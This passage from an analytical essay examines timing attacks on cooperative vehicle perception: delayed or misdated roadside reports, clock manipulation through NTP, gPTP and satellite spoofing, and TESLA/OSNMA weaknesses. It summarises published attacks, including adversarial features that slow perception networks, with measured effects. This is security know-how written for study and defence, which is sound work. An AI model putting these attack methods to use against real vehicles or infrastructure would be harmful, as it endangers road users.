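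| Correct arrival time | Did the message arrive when it would have without interference? | An attacker holds one report for 50 ms, and the vehicle fuses it at an age of 150 ms. |
| Freshness | Is fusion time minus capture time within the age limit? | The unit is overloaded and takes 400 ms to detect the car. |
| Uniqueness | Does the receiver accept each message at most once? | An attacker sends a copy 5 ms after the original, and the vehicle treats it as a second observation. |
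| Order | Is the message at least as recent as every message already accepted from this sender? | A large report takes 150 ms to transmit, and the next, smaller one overtakes it. |
| Correct timestamp | Is the timestamp within the allowed bound of the capture time? | The unit's clock is 40 ms fast. |
| Alignment between sources | Are the capture times of the combined measurements within the tolerance? | The vehicle combines reports from two units as if they were simultaneous, although their capture times are 150 ms apart. |

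Only two of these failures involve an attacker. Heavy load, uneven transmission times or a poor clock can cause the others, so a failed test does not prove an attack.

The definitions for message streams already cover uniqueness and order. A receiver can check both with a counter and no clock. Checking freshness and alignment requires timestamps, so those two checks are only as reliable as the timestamps.

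The timestamp test is harder to apply to predicted objects because the European standard timestamps them with the time the prediction is for. Suppose the roadside unit last detected the car 400 ms ago and has predicted its position up to the present. The report's timestamp is then correct under the standard, but the vehicle cannot tell from the timestamp that the measurement is 400 ms old.

### Late messages and misdated messages

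A message can be late and still have a correct timestamp. The receiver can then compute its age and either correct for it or reject the message. A misdated message is one whose timestamp differs from the capture time by more than the allowed bound, and the receiver computes the wrong age for it. If the timestamp error is the timestamp minus the capture time, then

claimed age = age − timestamp error + error of the receiver's clock

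If both clocks are fast by the same amount, the last two terms cancel and the claimed age is correct. Agreement between the vehicle's clock and the roadside unit's clock therefore matters more than either clock's agreement with true time.

The table applies this to the junction, with all times in milliseconds. The lidar pulse hits the car at 0 ms, the vehicle's own clock is correct, and the vehicle rejects any report whose claimed age is negative or above 300 ms.

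| Case | Timestamp | Fusion time | Age | Claimed age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | accepted, position correct |
| Late: an attacker holds the report for 400 ms | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | rejected as too old |
| Misdated: the unit's clock is 400 ms slow | −400 | 100 | 100 | 500 | rejected, although the report is fresh |
| Misdated: the unit's clock is 400 ms fast | 400 | 100 | 100 | −300 | rejected, because the timestamp is in the future |
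| Late and misdated: held for 400 ms, and the clock is 400 ms fast | 400 | 500 | 500 | 100 | accepted, position wrong by 6 m |

In the last case, the car has moved 7.5 m since the lidar pulse hit it, but the vehicle moves the car's reported position forward by only 1.5 m. The car is therefore 6 m closer to the junction than the vehicle calculates, even though the claimed age is the same as it would be if nothing were wrong.

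An attacker who can only delay messages has much less influence on the position. The vehicle corrects for the delay as long as the report is within the limit. Even if the car is braking at 4 m/s², the constant-velocity rule is wrong by only 18 cm when the report is 300 ms old. Once the delay exceeds the limit, the vehicle loses the report. That can still be dangerous, because a building hides the car and the vehicle may have no other way to detect it.

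Misdating without delay can also cause errors, but the age check limits their size. A report that has not been delayed is 100 ms old, so the vehicle accepts it only if its timestamp is at most 100 ms too late or 200 ms too early. The resulting position is at most 1.5 m too far from the junction or 3 m too close to it. If the attacker also delays the report, the age check no longer limits the error, because a later timestamp can offset a longer delay.

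Reports can also be misdated without any attack. If the roadside unit timestamped its reports when sending them rather than at capture, every claimed age would omit the detection time of about 52 ms, and the vehicle would always place the car about 80 cm too far from the junction.

A misdated message can displace a better one. *Susceptibility of Age of Gossip to Timestomping* (2022) examines networks in which nodes pass updates to one another and prefer those with the most recent timestamps. A malicious insider can relabel old packets as fresh, so that other nodes accept them and discard newer data, while it keeps sending at the usual rate to avoid suspicion. It can also give fresh packets earlier timestamps so that other nodes reject them. According to *Timeliness* (2023), a large, fully connected network can suppress the spread of stale data from an infected node if that node still accepts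 even a small fraction of incoming packets. A road junction with only a few participants has much less of this protection.

In the table, the late report and the report from the slow clock have the same claimed age of 500 ms. The vehicle cannot tell them apart, because it can calculate only

arrival time on its own clock − timestamp = time since capture + difference between the clocks

*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (2017) proves the corresponding result for one-way clock synchronisation protocols. Without further assumptions, a receiver cannot distinguish an attacker's delay from a clock error. Yet the two reports need different corrections. Moving the car forward by 7.5 m would be right for the late report, but for the report from the slow clock it would put the car 6 m too close to the junction.

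## Why neither property implies the other

At the junction, there is a case in which a receiver has message integrity without temporal integrity, and another in which the reverse is true. One counterexample is enough to refute each implication, so neither property implies the other. The junction also provides cases in which both properties hold or both fail.

### One case for each combination

The cases use the junction's usual timings, with arrival 80 ms after capture and fusion at 100 ms.

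| | Temporal integrity holds | Temporal integrity fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Message integrity holds** | The vehicle accepts the unit's report unchanged and knows that it is 100 ms old. | The vehicle accepts the unit's report unchanged but is wrong about its age, because an attacker held it for 400 ms or the unit's clock is slow. |
| **Message integrity fails** | An attacker moves the car back 30 m in the report and leaves the timestamp alone. The report arrives at 80 ms as usual. | An attacker gives a five-second-old report a current timestamp and sends it in the unit's name. |

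Holding both properties requires the most assumptions: only the unit may have its private key, the vehicle must verify signatures, the unit must read its clock at the moment of capture, and the two clocks must agree within the allowed bound. The report can still be wrong, because neither property covers errors from the lidar or the detection software.

The vehicle will accept an altered report on time only if it skips signature verification or the attacker has the unit's private key. The attacker's own key is not enough, because a false report that an insider signs in its own name does not violate message integrity. The attacker must also work fast, which is realistic, since the insider in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments prepared its false data within one lidar cycle. The attacker must also start from a real measurement. An invented report has no capture time for its timestamp to match,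 so the vehicle cannot be right or wrong about when the measurement took place.

For sensors inside one vehicle, Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that cryptography keeps the content genuine and only the timing is wrong. An attacker can then mislead the receiver just by holding a packet, unless the sensor data has timestamps, in which case the attacker must also disturb a clock. Likewise, the held report at the junction misleads only a vehicle that ignores timestamps or assumes the usual delay.

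Shahriar and colleagues give an example from a driving simulator, again inside one vehicle, in which both properties fail. Their attacker joins the internal network, poses as the lidar and publishes recorded scans with new timestamps. Each scan is genuine, but the lidar never produced it with that timestamp, so the message is a forgery. The attack works only if the receiver does not authenticate the sender, which is the default in ROS 2. A signature would stop the attack only if it covered the complete message rather than the scan alone.

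Shahriar and colleagues also let their attacker disturb clock synchronisation and take over a sensor's computer. Both attacks produce wrong timestamps but leave message integrity intact, because the named sender writes those timestamps itself.

### The timestamp is also content

Shahriar and colleagues describe their attacker as "timing-only" because it never changes the sensor data. But the timestamp is also part of the message, so changing it in transit violates message integrity just as editing the position would. The effect is also the same, since a 200 ms change shifts the car's estimated position by 3 m.

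If the unit signs the timestamp together with the rest of the report, any later edit is a forgery and the signature no longer verifies. The signature does not make the timestamp correct, however. Its error has two parts, and both arise before the unit signs:

timestamp error = (time when the unit reads its clock − capture time) + error of the unit's clock

The next table compares disturbances of 200 ms at different points. The vehicle's own clock is correct, all times are in milliseconds, and the car is approaching at 15 m/s.

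| Disturbance | Signature | Age | Claimed age | Estimated position of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | valid | 100 | 100 | correct |
| An attacker edits the timestamp after signing | invalid | – | – | none, because the vehicle rejects the report |
| The unit's clock is slow | valid | 100 | 300 | 3 m too close to the junction |
| Delay before the unit reads its clock | valid | 300 | 100 | 3 m too far from the junction |
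| Delay between reading the clock and signing | valid | 300 | 300 | correct |
| Delay in transit | valid | 300 | 300 | correct |

A signed timestamp cannot prevent the last two delays, but it lets the vehicle measure them, because an attacker cannot hide them by editing the timestamp. It does not let the vehicle measure the error from a slow clock or a delay before the unit reads its clock. Finkenzeller and colleagues mention varying processing times before timestamping as one reason timestamps cannot guarantee alignment. In Shahriar and colleagues' test network, for example, the sensor computers read the clock when they publish a message, so the timestamp does not reflect any earlier delay.

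Temporal integrity does not require message integrity, since an unsigned report on an undisturbed channel can have an accurate timestamp. Although neither property implies the other, a mechanism for one may need the other. On a channel that an attacker controls, a vehicle can check a report's age only if the attacker cannot edit the timestamp. Similarly, some broadcast authentication schemes rely on the receiver's clock, and a wrong clock can cause the receiver to accept a forgery.

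### Where researchers place timing

Researchers disagree about where timing belongs among the established security properties. A good test for each view is a report that arrives promptly but has the wrong timestamp. If the unit's clock is 150 ms slow, a report that is 100 ms old at fusion appears to be 250 ms old. The signature is valid and the claimed age is within the vehicle's limit of 300 ms, so the vehicle accepts the report. It then moves the car's estimated position forward by 3.75 m instead of 1.5 m, which places the car 2.25 m too close to the junction.

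Some definitions of authentication include recency. *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) ranks the guarantees that a protocol can give one participant, A, about another, B. "Aliveness" means only that B has run the protocol at some point. "Weak agreement" means that B ran it believing that the other party was A. "Non-injective agreement" adds that the two agree on their roles and on the exchanged data. "Injective agreement" adds that each of A's runs corresponds to a separate run of B, which rules out replays. None of these levels requires B's run to be recent, but Lowe adds recency as an optional condition. Cryptography textbooks similarly define "transaction authentication" as message authentication with guarantees of uniqueness and timeliness.

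The best argument for this view is that a replay misrepresents the sender. A bank that pays a replayed order is wrong about what its customer asked for, and a vehicle that mistakes an old report for a new one is wrong about what the unit is reporting now.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which AI software agents may contact each other and how many messages they may exchange. It defines message integrity as protection against unauthorised modification, forgery, replay and reordering, which covers part of temporal integrity. The definition does not mention delay, although the attacker in the paper's model can delay messages.

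The way they count messages shows why replay and reordering are easier to include than delay. In simplified form, each sender starts with a secret value s₀ and repeatedly applies a hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), …, sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁)

The sender's owner signs the last value, sₙ. The first message reveals sₙ₋₁, the next one sₙ₋₂, and so on, and the receiver checks each value by applying H to it. A replayed message contains a value already used, and a message out of order contains the wrong value. A message that an attacker has only delayed contains the right value and passes the check.

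Avizheh and colleagues set separate limits on a session's messages and its duration. Their guarantees are cryptographic, except those involving time, which depend on a trusted external clock. Because of this difference, if one of two agents is dishonest, the smaller of their two message limits still applies, but the only time limit that applies is the honest agent's own.

The misdated report violates none of these definitions. The unit sent it recently and only once, nobody changed it, and the unit and the vehicle agree on every value in it, including the wrong timestamp.

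A second view treats lateness as an availability problem. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "timeliness" and "availability" almost interchangeably. The argument is that late data is often as useless as no data, because a vehicle discards any report that exceeds its age limit and is then no better off than if the attacker had blocked the report. The taxonomy of Sayar and colleagues fits this view. None of its five top-level properties concerns time, and the only entry with "time" in its name, "engaging time controllability", comes under availability.

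Availability does not cover the misdated report either, because the report arrived on time and the vehicle used it. The vehicle is arguably worse off than if the report had never arrived, since it has no reason to be more cautious.

Finkenzeller et al. and Shahriar et al. instead treat timing as a security concern in its own right. Their best argument is that an attack on timing can succeed while the data stays authentic, unmodified and available. Shahriar et al. criticise earlier defences for overlooking timestamp integrity and data freshness. One such defence, PercepGuard, checks whether an object's motion fits its type. A replayed scan of a real car passes this check because the car did move that way at an earlier time.

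This view covers the misdated report, but whether the error is visible depends on the measure. Shahriar and colleagues' clock offset, the difference between timestamp and capture time, is 150 ms, which shows the error directly. Finkenzeller and colleagues' sampling offset is zero because the lidar measured on schedule. In their model, an error appears only if the fusion software uses the timestamp to pair the report with a scan from another moment.

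The table compares the classifications on three kinds of report, with an age limit of 300 ms:

| Classification | Report held for 400 ms | Old report sent again | Prompt but misdated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe's injective agreement with recency | violation | violation | no violation |
| Message integrity as defined by Avizheh and colleagues | no violation | violation | no violation |
| Availability | violation | no violation | no violation |
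| Timing as its own property | violation | violation | violation |

If integrity is defined narrowly enough for cryptography to enforce, ruling out the misdated report requires a separate property. A defender of the first view could broaden integrity to require every number in a message to be true. The misdated report would then violate integrity, but so would an honest report with a lidar error, and no signature or counter could guarantee the property. Replay and reordering fit either view, since counters can detect both.

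### Content failures and timing failures

Dependability theory, the study of how systems fail through accidents as well as attacks, has long made a similar distinction. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) separate content failures, in which the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, in which the information arrives too early or too late, or its duration is wrong. If both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted, for example by falling silent, or become erratic.

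This division resembles the one between message integrity and temporal integrity, but the two do not match:

| Situation | Message integrity | Temporal integrity | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker edits the position, and the vehicle does not verify signatures | fails | holds | content |
| An insider signs a false position | holds | holds | content |
| An attacker holds the report for 400 ms, and the vehicle treats it as current | holds | fails | timing |
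| The unit's clock is 150 ms slow | holds | fails | content |

The misdated report is a content failure because it arrives on time but contains a wrong number. Dependability theory classifies a failure by what the user of a service receives, whereas message integrity depends on who produced the message. The insider's report is therefore also a content failure, even though both properties hold.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that a system signals to its users from those it does not. A vehicle that discards a late report and warns its planner signals the failure, but a slow clock at the unit produces no warning. They also distinguish failures in which all users see the same incorrect service from those in which users see different service. The slow clock misdates the report for every vehicle, so vehicles that rely on the unit would agree on a wrong position. An attacker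 who delays the report to only one vehicle gives that vehicle a different picture from its neighbours', and comparing the pictures could expose the delay.

Failures can also spread between components and change type as they do. In Avižienis and colleagues' account, a component that delivers incorrect service acts as an external fault on the components that use it. For example, a late report about a car's position is a timing failure. If a vehicle treats that report as current, it produces its fused picture on time but shows the car in the wrong place, which is a content failure.

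### False content that makes the receiver late

Wang and colleagues' attack turns a content failure into a timing failure. The attacker is an insider who controls one participating vehicle and knows which perception model the victim uses. The attacker alters the neural features that vehicle shares, which makes the victim's network propose far more candidate objects than normal. With one model, AttFusion, the average rose from 44 to 1,236 candidates. The victim then has to compare candidates with one another to remove duplicates, and the time this takes can grow with the square of their number.

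Wang and colleagues tested four perception models on simulated traffic with two to five cooperating vehicles. They used three graphics cards. The slowest, an RTX 2080 Super, belongs to the computer in their test vehicle, but they fed simulated data into it and did not test the attack on the road. These are the average processing times per frame for that card and for the fastest:

| Model | RTX 2080 Super, normal | RTX 2080 Super, attacked | RTX 4090, normal | RTX 4090, attacked |
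|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 s | 2.981 s | 0.018 s | 1.290 s |
| CoAlign | 0.050 s | 4.078 s | 0.021 s | 1.728 s |
| V2VAM | 0.042 s | 1.011 s | 0.023 s | 0.478 s |
| Where2comm | 0.051 s | 2.251 s | 0.026 s | 1.040 s |

The paper's summary reports an average slowdown of more than 90 times, to over 3 seconds per frame, but those figures apply only to CoAlign on the slowest card. In 4.1 seconds, the car approaching the junction would travel 61 m.

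Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds to process, which they treat as the worst-case time to a collision. On the slowest card, attacks succeeded on every frame with CoAlign, at least 97% of frames with AttFusion and Where2comm, and only 15% with V2VAM. On the fastest card, they still succeeded on almost every frame with CoAlign, but on about 1% or fewer with the other three models. Even the smallest delay in the table, 0.478 seconds, is several lidar cycles long.

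Message integrity holds, as it does for any false report that an insider signs. Temporal integrity also holds, because the attack does not need to delay the message or falsify its timestamp. The fused picture is late, which also delays the data from honest participants and from the victim's own lidar. The victim's clock is still correct, so the victim can calculate how old the picture is. This particular failure can therefore fairly be called an availability failure.

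False content does not always cause a delay. Whether it does, and how long the delay is, depends on the receiver's software and hardware. Besides this attack, Wang and colleagues tested a standard method of altering features, designed to reduce accuracy rather than to cause delay. On the slowest card, it increased CoAlign's processing time from 0.050 to 1.646 seconds but reduced Where2comm's from 0.051 to 0.041 seconds.

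The attacker also has a timing problem, because when it prepares false features for one frame, it has only the victim's features from the previous frame. It has to estimate how they have changed and correct for it. On the fastest card, the attack increased Where2comm's processing time by only 70% without this correction, but by 48 times the normal time with it. The correction also strengthened the attacks on AttFusion and V2VAM, but the attack on CoAlign caused a longer delay without it.

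These results are for an attacker who fully knows the victim's model, and all four models fuse neural features. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on unknown models to future work, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in traffic where manufacturers use different networks.

A defence against false content can make the delay worse. Wang and colleagues tried ROBOSAC, which identifies malicious participants by running perception repeatedly. It restored accuracy, raising mean average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 1) from 0 under attack to between 0.71 and 0.77. But each repetition ran the slowed software again. For AttFusion, the added processing time rose from 81 to 778 times the normal time. On the fastest card, that would mean more than ten seconds per frame, and the car would have passed the junction long before the frame was processed.

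## How attacks on clocks defeat signed timestamps

### An age window that moves with the clocks

A signature protects the timestamp in a message, but an age check also uses the receiver's own clock, which no signature covers. The usual check accepts a message if

minimum ≤ arrival time − timestamp ≤ maximum

where the receiver reads the arrival time from its own clock. Suppose the vehicle at the junction sets the minimum to 0 and the maximum to 280 ms. Fusion follows arrival by 20 ms, so this corresponds to the age limit of 300 ms at fusion.

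Let the delay be the true time from capture to arrival, normally 80 ms, and suppose the roadside unit reads its clock at the moment of capture. The timestamp is then wrong by the unit's clock offset, and the arrival time is wrong by the vehicle's:

arrival time − timestamp = delay + vehicle's offset − unit's offset

The vehicle therefore accepts a report if

minimum + shift ≤ delay ≤ maximum + shift, where shift = unit's offset − vehicle's offset

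The window is always 280 ms wide, but any disagreement between the clocks moves it:

| Clock error | Delays the vehicle accepts | What happens to a report that arrives after 80 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 280 ms | accepted, appears 80 ms old |
| Vehicle's clock 60 ms slow | 60 to 340 ms | accepted, appears 20 ms old |
| Vehicle's clock 200 ms slow | 200 to 480 ms | rejected, timestamp in the future |
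| Vehicle's clock 250 ms fast | up to 30 ms | rejected as too old |
| Vehicle's clock one hour slow | one hour to one hour and 280 ms | rejected, timestamp in the future |

A fast clock at the unit has the same effect as a slow clock in the vehicle.

An attacker who controls only the vehicle's clock can cause limited position errors. If the clock is 60 ms slow, the vehicle misplaces the approaching car by 90 cm. If the clock is more than 80 ms slow or more than 200 ms fast, the vehicle rejects every prompt report, so the attacker can cut it off from the unit without interfering with any radio messages.

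An attacker who can also delay or replay messages can hide the delay with a matching clock error. If the vehicle's clock is an hour behind, the vehicle accepts an hour-old recording even with a narrower window, as long as the unit's certificate is still valid and the vehicle has no later report from the unit to compare it with.

### Half the difference between two delays

An attacker can make a clock wrong without forging a time message. Many devices set their clocks by exchanging messages with a server, for example through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). In such an exchange, a vehicle records the time T₁ on its own clock when it sends a request. The server records T₂ when it receives the request and T₃ when it replies, both on the server's clock, and includes them in the reply. The vehicle records T₄ on its own clock when the reply arrives.

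Let θ be how far the vehicle's clock is ahead of the server's, d₁ the travel time of the request and d₂ that of the reply. Then

T₁ − T₂ = θ − d₁

T₄ − T₃ = θ + d₂

These are two equations with three unknowns. NTP gets around this by assuming that both messages take equally long, in which case the travel times cancel in the average:

estimated offset = ½ [(T₁ − T₂) + (T₄ − T₃)] = θ + ½ (d₂ − d₁)

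The last term is the error. It is half the difference between the two travel times, and the vehicle cannot calculate it from the four recorded times.

Suppose the two clocks agree, each message takes 10 ms, and an attacker holds the reply for 100 ms. The vehicle calculates that its clock is 50 ms fast and sets it back, which makes it 50 ms slow. If the attacker holds the request instead, the clock ends up 50 ms fast. Every packet is authentic in both cases. Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024) point out in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* that this weakness remains in Network Time Security (NTS), which adds cryptographic protection to NTP. NTS protects the contents of the messages, but the vehicle's estimate of its clock error also depends on when they arrive. At the junction, a vehicle with a clock 50 ms slow would misplace the car by 75 cm.

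The same error can occur without an attacker. If messages take 30 ms in one direction and 10 ms in the other, the clock will be wrong by 10 ms.

The vehicle can still limit the possible error. Neither travel time can be negative, so the two equations give

T₁ − T₂ ≤ θ ≤ T₄ − T₃

These limits are d₁ + d₂ apart, which is the round-trip time. The estimate lies halfway between them, so it can be wrong by at most half the round-trip time. In the example with the held reply, the limits are −10 and 110 ms, so the estimate of 50 ms could be wrong by up to 60 ms. Anderson and colleagues prove that an attacker who delays messages can only move these limits further apart. The true offset stays between them as long as the attacker cannot forge the server's times or tamper with the vehicle's oscillator.

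A vehicle that discards every exchange with a round trip above 40 ms keeps its synchronisation error below 20 ms, in which time the approaching car travels 30 cm. *Authenticated Network Time Synchronization* (Dowling, Stebila and Zaverucha, 2016) gives a security proof for an authenticated version of NTP.

An attacker, or just a busy network, can make every exchange too slow for such a limit, leaving the vehicle's clock to run without correction. Anderson and colleagues account for this by widening both limits by the most the oscillator could have drifted since the last synchronisation.

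### When two-way synchronisation is secure

In *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, Narula and Humphreys ask what a protocol needs to keep the clock error below a chosen limit L, or else raise an alarm. They prove that three conditions are necessary:

- **Both devices send unpredictable signals.** Otherwise an attacker can imitate the time message and deliver it early, then hold the reply by the same amount. The clock is wrong, but the round-trip time looks normal.
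- **No other path is faster by more than L.** An attacker with a faster path can do the same thing using genuine messages.
- **The time server knows what round-trip time to expect, and can measure it, to within L.** Otherwise added delay looks like ordinary variation. The expected time has to include the pause before the other device replies.

Slightly stricter versions of these conditions are provably sufficient. An attacker who delays either message lengthens the round trip. To hide the extra time, the attacker must make the other message arrive early, which requires forging it or sending it faster than light.

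The conditions are realistic on a good wired network. Narula and Humphreys simulated a connection through ten routers and found an average round-trip time of 80 microseconds (µs), with a standard deviation of 17 µs. Averaging ten exchanges reduced the standard deviation to about 5 µs, so a server could detect an added delay of a few tens of microseconds.

A vehicle on a mobile network is in a worse position. Suppose its target for L is 10 ms and its time messages take about 24 ms, the average for the object lists that Ning and colleagues sent over 5G. A direct radio link over the same distance could be more than 10 ms faster, which would violate the second condition. If the round-trip time also varies by more than 10 ms, the third condition fails too. The vehicle still has the weaker guarantee of half the round-trip time.

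The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which many networks use when clocks must agree to within a microsecond, does not, as specified, meet the conditions. PTP measures the round-trip time and uses it to estimate the path delay, but does not compare the round-trip time with a value known in advance. An attacker who delays messages in one direction therefore corrupts the estimate without triggering an alarm.

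One-way time broadcasts cannot meet the conditions because the receiver has no round trip to measure. Narula and Humphreys consider several partial remedies, which make an attack harder but do not guarantee its detection. A receiver can look for an unusually strong signal, but an attacker may be able to cancel the genuine one so that the total strength stays normal. It can also check the signal's direction, but this fails if the attacker is in line with the transmitter. Several receivers can compare their times, which exposes an attack on some of them but not a coordinated attack on all.

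### Satellite time

Satellite navigation is a one-way broadcast. A receiver works out its position and the time together from the arrival times of several satellites' signals, so false signals can corrupt both. False signals that shift all the apparent arrival times by the same amount can corrupt the time while leaving the position almost unchanged.

Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, examined a recording of such an attack from JammerTest 2024, a campaign in Norway that exposed commercial receivers to real jamming and false signals. The receiver, a high-precision u-blox model, does not log its internal clock solution, so Baweja reconstructed it from the raw measurements. The attack moved the receiver's time by about 1.01 ms. The receiver reported throughout that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds (ns) or better, which understated the error by a factor of about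 20,000.

A receiver could check satellite time against its own oscillator, but it continually corrects that oscillator using satellite time. If the attacker changes the time slowly enough, the oscillator follows and the check does not detect the attack. Baweja therefore argues that this type of check cannot limit the undetected error to any finite value. With the settings in the paper, a shift of less than 11 ns per second would never be detected and could add up to almost 1 ms per day. On the recorded attack, the check raised an alarm only after the error had reached 0.99 ms.

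Comparing the satellites with one another worked better. Without an attack, the clock errors calculated from individual satellites agreed to within about 22 ns. The attacker's equipment did not reproduce this agreement, and the comparison raised an alarm about four minutes before the attacker fully captured the receiver. By then the error was between 0.3 and 3.7 µs, depending on how one extrapolates the receiver's normal drift.

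Baweja's bound applies from that alarm onwards, when the receiver stops following the satellites and relies on its oscillator:

undetected error ≤ 5 × 22 ns + uncertainty in the oscillator's drift since the alarm

This gives a bound of 114 ns after one second and 458 ns after a minute. The second figure could be from 223 to 1,205 ns, because the recording was too short to measure the oscillator's long-term stability. The bound does not cover the error before the alarm, and a more precise attacker might not trigger the alarm at all. Baweja calibrated the bound on one receiver in one campaign and did not test it against an independent measurement of the true time.

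A clock error of one millisecond is a thousand times what some power grids and telephone networks can tolerate, but the car at the junction travels only 1.5 cm in that time. An attacker who shifts a vehicle's clock slowly enough to escape detection would need more than three months to shift it by 100 ms. Large, fast shifts are a greater threat to shared perception, but a vehicle can detect them if it has a clock that the satellites do not control. That clock need not be exceptionally accurate, since the receiver's own clock drifted by only 27 ns per second before the attack, or 2.3 ms per day if that rate held.

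False signals move the age window only if they shift the roadside unit's clock and the vehicle's clock by different amounts, as happens when the signals reach only one of them. A roadside unit is a particularly useful target because it stays in one place and its timestamps affect every vehicle that listens to it.

### One master clock inside the vehicle

Inside a vehicle, the computers that handle the cameras, the lidar and the fusion software also need a common time. Vehicles with automotive Ethernet commonly use gPTP, a version of PTP in which one device, the grandmaster, distributes its time to all the others. Each device advertises the quality of its clock, and the one that advertises the best clock automatically becomes the grandmaster. As Shahriar and colleagues point out, gPTP has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so a device can advertise a better clock than it has.

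The test used a network of four small computers. Two replayed recorded camera and lidar data, one fused the data, and the fourth took part only in time synchronisation. The fourth computer won the election by advertising a superior clock, which the protocol's rules allow, and from then on it set the time for the whole network.

For five seconds, the attack repeatedly set the sensors' clocks back by 0.2 seconds. The robot software would not publish a message with an earlier timestamp than the last one, so the sensors stopped sending data until their clocks caught up. They then resumed with timestamps close to the last ones, although at least 0.2 seconds had passed. The camera and lidar computers recovered at different speeds, and the fusion software began to pair measurements that had similar timestamps but came from different moments, which reduces detection accuracy.

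This evidence comes from sensor data inside one vehicle, but messages between vehicles would be vulnerable to an even simpler manipulation. If a false grandmaster gradually shifted every clock in the vehicle by 200 ms, the vehicle's own sensors would stay aligned because their offsets would be equal. But the age window for messages from outside would also shift by 200 ms, and every message the vehicle sent would carry a signed but wrong timestamp.

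### Four properties of a sound clock

Synchronisation is only one part of timekeeping. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of clock security, also examine the hardware that generates a regular signal, usually a quartz crystal, and the software that turns this signal into a time of day. They find that earlier research has mostly studied synchronisation protocols and often overlooked the other two. By their definition, an ideal clock has four properties:

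1. It never moves backwards.
2. It runs at a constant rate.
3. Its rate matches that of a reference clock.
4. It counts from the same starting point as the reference clock.

They distinguish three types of attack by the properties that each violates. The last column applies them to the age check at the junction:

| Attack | Properties violated | Effect on the age window |
|---|---|---|
| Time travel: the clock jumps backwards or forwards | 1 and 4 | The window jumps to a new position. |
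| Time warping: the clock runs too fast or too slow | 3 | The window moves further away the longer the attack lasts. |
| Increased uncertainty: the clock becomes less precise | 2 | The window moves back and forth unpredictably. |

The false grandmaster's backward steps are time travel. The slow satellite attack is time warping, and a threshold for sudden jumps would miss it.

Some attacks target hardware and software that no synchronisation protocol protects. Shining a laser on a quartz crystal can change its frequency, although this requires physical access. An attacker who controls a vehicle's operating system could give each sensor's software a clock that runs at a different rate. Nasrullah and Anwar argue that the attacker could disrupt perception this way without knowing anything about the machine learning involved. This attack would also defeat the round-trip limits, because Anderson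 and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the receiver's clock.

### Authentication that depends on the time

A wrong clock can make receivers misjudge the age of genuine messages and, with some authentication schemes, accept forged ones. The best-known such scheme is TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication).

To make message authentication codes usable for broadcasts, TESLA has the sender compute the tag with a key that nobody else has yet and publish that key after a delay Θ. Receivers store the message and its tag until the key arrives. They then check that the key belongs to a hash chain whose final value the sender has signed, and use the key to verify the tag. One signature can therefore cover a long series of messages, which saves bandwidth.

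Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge a tag. A valid tag is therefore evidence of who sent the message only if the message and tag arrived before the sender released the key. The receiver can check cryptographically that the tag matches and the key is genuine, but it needs its clock to decide whether the message arrived in time.

For example, suppose Θ is 30 seconds and a receiver accepts a message only if it arrives within 15 seconds of its scheduled transmission. A forger has to wait for the key, so the earliest forgery arrives after 30 seconds. If the receiver's clock is 20 seconds slow, the forgery appears to arrive after 10 seconds and the receiver accepts it. If the clock is 20 seconds fast, genuine messages appear 20 seconds late and the receiver rejects them. Anderson and colleagues likewise observe that a fast clock causes false alarms, while a slow clock removes the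 protection without warning.

The same clock shift has a worse result in TESLA than in the age window. With a slow clock, a vehicle checking a report's age might accept an old report that the roadside unit really did produce, whereas a TESLA receiver might accept a message that the sender never produced. In TESLA, a failure of temporal integrity can therefore lead to a failure of message integrity.

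Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, uses TESLA in its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The initial service began on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) states that receivers must be synchronised to Galileo's time within a given accuracy so that they can detect replayed data.

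A receiver cannot safely meet that requirement by taking the time from Galileo, because it would be relying on the signals it needs to check. An attacker could repeat the satellite signals with a gradually increasing delay. A clock that followed them would fall behind until forgeries made with published keys appeared to arrive on time. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that every such receiver needs a clock that is set through a two-way exchange and never adjusted by satellite signals. They expect autonomous cars to check this clock often over the internet, while aircraft might rely on a more stable clock between maintenance sessions.

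In the original version of TESLA, sender and receiver can choose a Θ that suits their connection. Galileo broadcasts to all receivers with one fixed Θ, so each receiver has to keep its own clock accurate enough for that value. The tolerance is measured in seconds, so the held reply that made the vehicle's clock 50 ms slow would not matter. Authenticated network time with a limit on the round-trip time would be accurate enough.

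Even with a correct clock, OSNMA protects only part of what determines a vehicle's time. It authenticates the data in the signal but not the ranging measurements, which depend on when the signal arrives. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service does not by itself guarantee that a computed navigation solution is authentic. It also restricts OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement the service. This restriction matters for cars, since EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* mentions autonomous driving as an area where new possibilities are emerging.

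### Two wrong clocks that agree

A receiver has no direct access to the true time, so in practice OSNMA's time check compares two clock readings:

|receiver's reference time − Galileo time in the signal| < B

The bound B is typically between 15 and 30 seconds. This test shows only whether the two times agree, and *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes attacks that exploit this limitation. If a receiver gets its reference time from an unprotected source, such as unauthenticated NTP, an attacker may be able to shift both times by the same amount.

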